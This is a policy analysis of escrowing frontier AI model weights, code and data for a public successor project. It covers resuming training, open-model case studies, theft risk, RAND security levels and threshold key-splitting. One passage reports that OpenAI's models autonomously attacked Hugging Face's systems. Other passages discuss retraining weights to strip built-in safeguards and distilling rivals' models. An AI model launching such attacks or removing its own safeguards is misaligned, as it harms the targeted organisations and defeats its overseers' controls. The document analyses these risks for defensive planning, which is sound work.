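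The code may also depend on particular chips. Google trains its models on processors of its own design, and Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's. Engineers write routines optimized for each type of chip and split the model across chips to suit the network connecting them. A successor with a different cluster would have to rewrite some of those routines, then find out whether any change in the results came from a mistake or from ordinary rounding differences.

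A lab may not be allowed to pass on licensed data or other companies' code, which the EscrowTech article calls the "flow-down" problem. The article suggests negotiating the right to pass the material on in the vendor's contract with the supplier, buying support directly from the supplier, or finding a substitute. These remedies work better for a spell checker than for a licensed archive of news articles or medical records, which may have no substitute. Even well-documented code can include parts whose licences are unclear. When Weigl and colleagues examined their open-source music player, their software could not identify the licences of nine bundled libraries.

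Reinforcement learning adds dependencies on outside services. A lab may rent practice environments from a specialist firm or use another company's model as a grader. If the supplier cuts off access or changes the grader, the deposited code will still run, but it may reward different behaviour. The project should have the lab obtain copies of the environments and graders where it can, and save a large set of scored attempts so that a successor can train or calibrate a replacement grader.

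A successor also needs enough computing power. A run that takes 90 days on 10,000 processors would take 900 days on 1,000, even if the smaller cluster were just as efficient. At the rate METR reported, time horizons would double about eight times before the run finished.

### Open models as natural experiments

Some developers publish much of what a deposit would contain, and outsiders' attempts to use it give an idea of how well a successor might do.

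Ai2, a non-profit institute, released OLMo 3 in November 2025 in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. It published the weights, data, training code and evaluation software, along with checkpoints from different stages of training. Anyone with suitable processors can run or fine-tune the model using public software.

Earlier OLMo models provide some of the most useful evidence about resuming training. For *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues loaded intermediate checkpoints of models with up to 7 billion parameters, restored the optimizer state and continued training on the original data. They inserted passages of invented facts to see how the models learned and forgot them. The resumed runs worked well enough for them to measure small changes from one training step to the next.

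In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025), Springer, Goyal and other outside researchers compared checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 2.3 trillion tokens did better than the one trained on 3 trillion. The final weights may therefore not be the best starting point for a successor, which is a reason to keep some earlier checkpoints.

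Apertus is closer to a public project. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and released it in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters. The team published the weights, training code, intermediate checkpoints and scripts for reconstructing the data. The telecoms company Swisscom and the non-profit Public AI offered the model to users, which shows that organisations other than its developers could run it. However, Swisscom was a launch partner and could ask the developers for help.

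Retraining a model of this size to test whether a published recipe works would be expensive. The Swiss team estimated that the larger version would take about 90 days on 4,096 processors once everything was set up. At the earlier price of $3 per processor-hour, that comes to about $27 million.

The Chinese lab DeepSeek published less when it released R1 in January 2025, but the model was much larger, with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek released the weights and a technical report, but not the training data or the full training code. Microsoft was offering R1 to its cloud customers within about ten days. In February, the search company Perplexity released a version fine-tuned to answer questions on which the original followed Chinese censorship, and reported that the model's reasoning had not suffered.

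Reproducing R1's training was harder. Open-R1, a project led by the AI company Hugging Face, set out to rebuild the missing data and code in three steps. In May 2025 it announced that it had finished the first, with a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched a small model DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. Hugging Face had also trained its model on R1's answers, so the result shows how useful existing weights can be for making training data, but not that Hugging Face could have produced R1 itself, which was the aim of the later steps.

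*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, shows more clearly how much the report had left out. When they applied DeepSeek's published reinforcement-learning method to the same 32-billion-parameter starting model, it scored 30 on a mathematics competition, compared with the 47 DeepSeek had reported. They concluded that the report had probably omitted important details. After developing several changes of their own, they reached 50 in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. An expert team could therefore make up for the missing knowledge, but it had to do new research, as the British bomb designers had.

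All these models are smaller than the trillion-parameter example, and OLMo and Apertus are much smaller. Their developers also wrote their documentation for outsiders and wanted them to succeed, while a contractor lab might be handing its work to a competitor. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a public project can demand the code and data that DeepSeek withheld. Outsiders ran and fine-tuned R1, so the results for running and fine-tuning probably apply to a frontier model. The results for resuming training are much less certain at that scale, where the code has to coordinate thousands of processors.

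### Help from AI agents

A successor in 2026 can use AI agents, which earlier successors lacked. An agent can read a large codebase quickly, trace which programs depend on which, and write an architecture description, which was missing from Weigl and colleagues' test deposit. Agents now write most of the code at leading labs, and METR has measured rapid improvement on software tasks.

Agents should be most useful where the deposit contains known results to check their work against. For example, an agent could rewrite a routine for a different chip and revise it until its results matched the original's. It could also rebuild a missing test environment and check it against saved scores. This could greatly shorten the work of moving the code to a new cluster.

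If nobody recorded the reason for a decision, an agent may be able to rediscover it by experiment. At the earlier estimate of $14,000 for a model like Gensyn's, testing 100 unexplained choices would cost $1.4 million, which is cheap compared with a frontier run. However, some choices matter only in larger models or late in training, and small experiments would miss their effects.

The best agent may belong to the displaced lab, which could refuse to supply it or restrict its use, as OpenAI's terms already do for most work on competing models. A project could instead use another vendor's agent, a publicly released model, or the deposited model if it is good at programming. The licence should explicitly allow this last option. The deposited model could then study the lab's code on the project's own machines, without the code being shown to another company.

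Heavy use of agents may also change what a lab leaves behind. Engineers have to give agents instructions in words, so saved transcripts could preserve reasons that engineers once kept in their heads. But the engineers may understand the resulting code less well, which would make them less useful to a successor lab that hired them.

### Prospects for each use

*Running the existing model* should be possible within days or weeks if the successor has enough processors of the right kind. Experience with R1 is good evidence for this, although R1's developer had designed the release for outsiders. The most likely cause of a long delay would be that the successor cannot obtain the processors.

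*Fine-tuning* should also work, and a competent successor lab can supply most of what fine-tuning needs. The lab would have more trouble fine-tuning by reinforcement learning if the graders ran on systems outside the escrow.

Another lab could realistically resume training if it took over the same cluster, or a very similar one, along with the matching code. On different chips, adapting and checking the code could take longer than the rest of the training run. The lab might then do better to fine-tune the latest checkpoint and put most of its effort into the next model.

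*Training the next model* depends most on who the successor is. An experienced frontier lab has its own code and judgement, and would probably take only the data, environments and records of failures from the deposit. A new public team would have to rely on the whole deposit, and its first model would probably fall short of what the old lab could have made. The deposit could still save either team a great deal of work.

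### Records that would narrow the gap

The project can ask the lab to write down more as it works, because engineers are unlikely to reconstruct their reasons accurately a year later and have little incentive to try after losing the contract.

| Record | What it should contain | How it would help |
|---|---|---|
| Annotated run log | Every time staff stopped, restarted or adjusted a run, what they had noticed and what they expected to happen | The successor would recognise the same warning signs |
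| Register of failed experiments | The idea, the size of the test, the result and whether anyone thought it worth trying again | It would avoid repeating failures, or rejecting an idea that had failed only at small scale |
| Decision notes | The reason for each unusual setting and what went wrong without it | It would know which apparent mistakes to leave alone |
| List of dependencies | Each outside service, dataset and program, with its licence and a contact | It could start negotiating at once |
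| Agent transcripts | Instructions to coding agents and the agents' explanations of major changes | It could find out why the code took its present form |

The register of failures would probably be the most valuable item to a competitor, so labs will be reluctant to provide it. A project could limit the register to experiments the project paid for.

These records would not prevent every Fogbank-like mistake, because nobody can explain the importance of something they have not noticed. Keeping the original raw data and the exact old software would help, because a successor could then reproduce the old result before trying to improve it. If the cleaned-up pipeline later produces a worse model, the successor can reverse the changes one at a time until it finds the cause.

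People can pass on some of what records leave out. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes efforts to preserve weapons knowledge that include training as well as archives. A public project could similarly place a few of its own engineers in the contractor lab to run parts of the work themselves, though between them they would need to cover every part. More than 20 British scientists worked at Los Alamos during the war, but none had learned how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium, so their colleagues in Britain had to work it out again.

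## Whether extra copies add to the risk of theft and misuse

Each extra copy of a deposit gives thieves another target, with its own staff, computers and suppliers through which they might get in. The run logs and decision notes would help a thief as much as they would help a successor. A government that holds the weights could also misuse them by retraining the model to remove restrictions the lab had built in.

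Supporters of custody can reply that a government can guard a copy as it guards nuclear secrets, a level of security few companies could match. They can also argue that leaving the only copy with a private lab concentrates power too, because the lab's managers alone decide how the model changes and who may use it.

### RAND's five security levels

Debate about protecting weights usually starts from a framework by RAND (2024), an American research organisation that interviewed 32 experts. The framework ranks a system by the strongest attackers it would probably stop.

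| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Example of a measure RAND expects |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Logins that need more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Weights stay on servers, and staff track every copy |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Staff use the weights through software that makes copying difficult |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
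| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage has no connection to outside networks |

RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" among 38 ways to steal weights, and warns that one such copy can defeat otherwise comprehensive security. From security level 2 (SL2) upwards, it expects an organisation to keep all its copies on a limited number of monitored systems. This doesn't rule out a copy outside the lab, but its holder would need to be at least as secure as the lab.

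The framework also lends some support to the case for custody. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that protection against the most capable states could take many years, and suggests keeping weights in a small number of physical locations.

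The levels rest on expert judgement, not measured rates of theft. RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state.

### Security at labs and public agencies

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts the frontier labs at roughly SL3, with a few measures at Anthropic closer to SL4. That would leave them exposed to state attackers. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (August 2025) criticised the labs' plans to improve security. Google DeepMind planned for SL4 at most, and the article described Anthropic's promise to protect weights from states as hard to believe without a more detailed plan.

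There were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is only mildly reassuring, because copying a file leaves the original in place, and RAND notes that most advanced intruders go undiscovered for years.

By 2024, RAND had found one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked and could not be recovered. Meta's LLaMA appeared online in 2023 after the company had sent it to outside researchers, and an employee of an early customer leaked a Mistral model in early 2024. Both models leaked after their developers had given copies to outsiders, which is good evidence for the objection that extra copies add to the risk.

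The incidents of 2026 mostly involved source code and unauthorised access to models. In March, Anthropic accidentally published 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code, according to the OECD incident database entry *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). In April, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's unreleased Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Hackers then stole source code, some of it related to training, from the French lab Mistral, according to OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026). Mistral said its core systems were unaffected.

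The attackers could also be AI systems. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #78* that in July, Hugging Face, a platform that stores many developers' models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems, and that OpenAI later revealed its own models were responsible. An escrow agent holding several labs' deposits would be a similar target.

Hackers also attacked public agencies this autumn. *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026) described attacks on systems at the Treasury, the CIA, the FBI and the office of the director of national intelligence. On 1 December, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks on federal and state bodies by people using AI tools (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). Four days later, *China-linked Hackers Likely Breached US Agencies like FBI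 and CIA, Using AI* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that China-linked hackers were probably behind two of the breaches. RAND cites older cases, including one in which WikiLeaks obtained a collection of CIA hacking tools.

An agency's office email may be far easier to break into than its most secret network, so these breaches do not show that stealing from an isolated, classified machine such as Los Alamos's Venado would be easy. But a project can't assume that a copy is safe just because a government holds it. It would have to judge the particular building, network and staff, as it would with a company.

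### What a second and third copy add

Suppose thieves have a 2% chance each year of stealing any given copy, and the chances are independent. The chance that they steal at least one is:

- one copy: 1 − 0.98 = 2%
- three copies: 1 − 0.98³ ≈ 5.9%

Over five years, the chance rises to 9.6% for one copy and 26% for three.

In practice, some copies would be safer than others. Suppose the yearly chance of theft is 2% at the lab, 0.5% in a well-guarded public vault and 4% at an ordinary escrow agent. With copies at the lab and the vault, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 2.5%. Adding the agent raises it to 6.4%. A patient attacker would also look for the least protected copy, so the choice of holder can matter more than the number of copies.

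The chances would not be independent either. The three sites might run the same software, buy from the same supplier or employ people who trained at the same lab. If each copy has a 2% chance of being stolen, the chance of at least one theft must lie between 2% and 6%, so the 5.9% figure is close to the worst case. The chance would be near 2% if almost every theft came from a weakness all three sites shared.

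However, a new copy can make existing copies less safe. The continuous mirror described earlier needs a permanent link between the lab and the project, which an intruder at one end might use to reach the other. Equipment that lets data travel only from the lab to the project would reduce this danger, though the project would still have to inspect what arrived.

A deposit is worth holding only if its value exceeds the expected harm from the added risk of theft. In the earlier calculation, a tested deposit that saves $500 million, and that the project expects to need about once in five years, was worth $90 million a year. If a theft would do $10 billion of harm, each extra percentage point of yearly risk adds $100 million a year in expected harm, so the deposit must add less than 0.9 points. The public vault, which adds about 0.5, would meet that limit, but the escrow agent, which adds about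 3.9, would not. If the model could help someone cause a catastrophe, the harm might be so large that even a deposit in the vault would not be worth holding.

### Code, methods and data

Weights are in some ways the easiest part of a deposit to protect, because they are so large. If a vault's connection sent out only one megabyte a second, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take 23 days, which would give the guards time to notice. At that speed, copying 100 megabytes of training code would take less than two minutes. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits are practical.

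Methods can leak without anyone taking a file. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) note that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. They cite an estimate that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

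At that rate, a rival whose methods were two years out of date would need eight times as much computing. The $65 million training run in the earlier example would cost it $520 million, so stolen methods could save it $455 million on one run. They would also help with later models, whereas stolen weights lose value as newer models appear. If the deposit included hospital records, a theft could also breach patients' privacy, and training a new model would not undo that harm.

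Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing sensitive knowledge into compartments, so that at the higher levels no single insider can see all of it. But a complete deposit gathers the pipeline, graders and register of failed experiments in one place. The project could keep these as separate encrypted packages with different guardians, and bring them together only for a test or a release. This would slow a successor down and make it harder to check that the packages fit together.

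Withholding copies does not keep a lab's capabilities secret either. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports a September 2026 warning from three US agencies that six firms based in China had used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation produces an imitation, not the original weights, so it weakens the argument for secrecy but does not remove it.

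### Retraining by the custodian

Many of a model's safeguards are trained into its weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary who obtained the weights could remove them. A government with a lawful copy would be technically able to do the same. Perplexity's retraining of DeepSeek's R1, described earlier, shows that a capable outsider can change which questions a model will answer. Cost would not stop a government if the computing came to roughly the $37,000 estimated earlier for a fine-tuning test.

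There is no well-documented public case of a government doing this to a model that a lab handed over. But the US Defense Department's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude makes the motive plausible.

A licence can forbid retraining, but someone has to detect breaches. Comparing hashes would show whether officials had altered the registered copy, but not whether they had duplicated the weights and retrained the duplicate on another machine. A safer approach is to prevent officials from duplicating the weights, for example by giving them only the restricted software access that RAND expects at SL3, and to have outsiders inspect the logs.

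*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes, as a further check, a board of technical experts with legal power to approve or block decisions such as training a new model. It also proposes separating the team that measures risks from the people who manage them. A public project could require the board's approval for any retraining, though the check would be weak if one government appointed most of the board.

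A lab with the only copy also needs oversight, because it can retrain the model without telling anyone, and its customers see only a change in the answers. A copy in public custody would let a project compare versions and continue without the lab if the lab abused its position. But it would also give a second organisation the ability to misuse the model. The best way to reduce both dangers is to require several parties to act together to open the public copy.

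### Dividing the key among eight members

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes that a project modelled on Intelsat encrypt its weights and give a part to each founding member. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but major decisions would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. A companion piece, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, says the design should prevent the leading country from sliding into dictatorship. The project would also share benefits with countries outside it, so that they have less reason to steal weights.

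An eight-member project could encrypt its whole deposit and divide only the key among the members, so that any five of them can open the deposit. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method, threshold secret sharing, in 1979. Two points determine a straight line, and five points determine a curve whose formula goes up to x⁴. The example below uses 7 as the key, though a real key might have 78 digits.

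1. The person setting up the system picks four random numbers, here 3, 5, 2 and 4, and writes the formula f(x) = 7 + 3x + 5x² + 2x³ + 4x⁴. At x = 0, the formula gives the key.
2. That person calculates f(1) to f(8), divides each result by the prime number 11 and keeps the remainder. The remainders are 10, 3, 10, 8, 4, 2, 3 and 5. Each member receives one as its share.
3. The person destroys the formula and the key.
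4. To open the deposit, five members multiply their shares by publicly known numbers and add the results. Members 1 to 5 calculate (5 × 10) − (10 × 3) + (10 × 10) − (5 × 8) + (1 × 4) = 84. Dividing 84 by 11 leaves 7, the key.

If members 1, 2 and 3 refuse, the others can still open the deposit, using different multipliers: (70 × 8) − (224 × 4) + (280 × 2) − (160 × 3) + (35 × 5) = −81. Adding 88, a multiple of 11, gives 7 again. If a fourth member refuses, nobody can open the deposit, and if four members lose their shares, it stays locked permanently.

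If members 1 to 4 conspire, they can calculate everything in step 4 except the last term. They get 80, which leaves 3 when divided by 11, so they know that the key is 3 plus member 5's share, less 11 if the total is above 10. But that share could be any number from 0 to 10, so all eleven possible keys are equally likely, however much computing power the four members have.

The choice of threshold is a compromise. If each member independently had a 20% chance of refusing or being out of reach, there would be a 5.6% chance that fewer than five were available. A threshold of four would reduce the chance of having too few members to 1%, but then four could conspire. However, members are unlikely to act independently. Five close allies might behave as a single member, so the project should consider likely alliances when choosing the threshold.

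#### Stored copies and working copies

A split key makes extra backups much less dangerous, because an encrypted file is useless to a thief who can't also get five shares. The project could keep several encrypted copies in case of fire. The lab could add new material every day with a "public key", which can lock a file but not open it, so members would not have to meet for each deposit. Members can also unlock a single file jointly without assembling the key in one place. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include this kind of threshold cryptography among the measures for the third of their five levels.

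None of this protects a model in use, because processors ordinarily need the unencrypted weights to run or train it. *CloakLM* (2026) notes that training tends to happen on purpose-built clusters, while models in service may run on rented processors in shared data centres. RAND recommends "confidential computing", in which special hardware protects data while the processor works on it. In 2024 RAND thought this was feasible in the near term but not ready for everyday use.

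Testing also requires an unencrypted copy. The project could test a finished model in a guarded facility, encrypt it and record the encrypted file's hash. A matching hash a year later would show that nobody had altered the file, without anyone decrypting it. But new checkpoints and code need new tests, and each test puts unencrypted material on a working machine. If the project tested its deposit every day, an unencrypted copy would almost always exist somewhere. It might therefore test the code daily but decrypt the full weights only at major releases.

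### Who could open, change and watch each copy

| Arrangement | Who can open a copy | Who can change the model | Who would notice theft or misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service contract | The lab, and perhaps its cloud provider | The lab | The lab; the project sees only the model's answers |
| Ordinary escrow | The lab, and the agent unless the lab encrypts the deposit | The lab, and a successor after release | The lab and the agent, each for its own copy |
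| Escrow with a five-of-eight key | The lab for its working copy; any five members for the deposit | The lab, or five members together | Members see each request for their shares, but five who conspired could bypass the rest |
| Government custody | The lab and the government | Both | Each for its own copy, unless outsiders can inspect the logs |
| Training on the project's computers | Staff of both with access to the machines | Both | Both, if they share the logs |

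Ordinary escrow looks weakest in this comparison if the agent can read the deposit, because it adds a holder who may owe no more than a year's fees for a leak. Encrypting the deposit and splitting the key would remove most of that weakness, but the agent could then not test anything by itself. Government custody allows frequent testing but requires trusting officials with unencrypted copies. Training on the project's own computers avoids creating a second working copy, but a single successful break-in would then expose everything.

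The project also needs to hear about a theft quickly, because a holder may prefer to hide it. A policy proposal by Anthropic (2026) would class both the unauthorised copying of a model's weights and their malicious modification as critical safety incidents. The proposal is aimed at large developers, so the project would have to put a similar definition into its agreements with escrow agents and member governments, and require each of them to report within a day. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recommends preparing a detailed plan for responding to weight theft. For a split deposit, that plan should include replacing every member's share as soon as one goes missing, before a thief can collect five.
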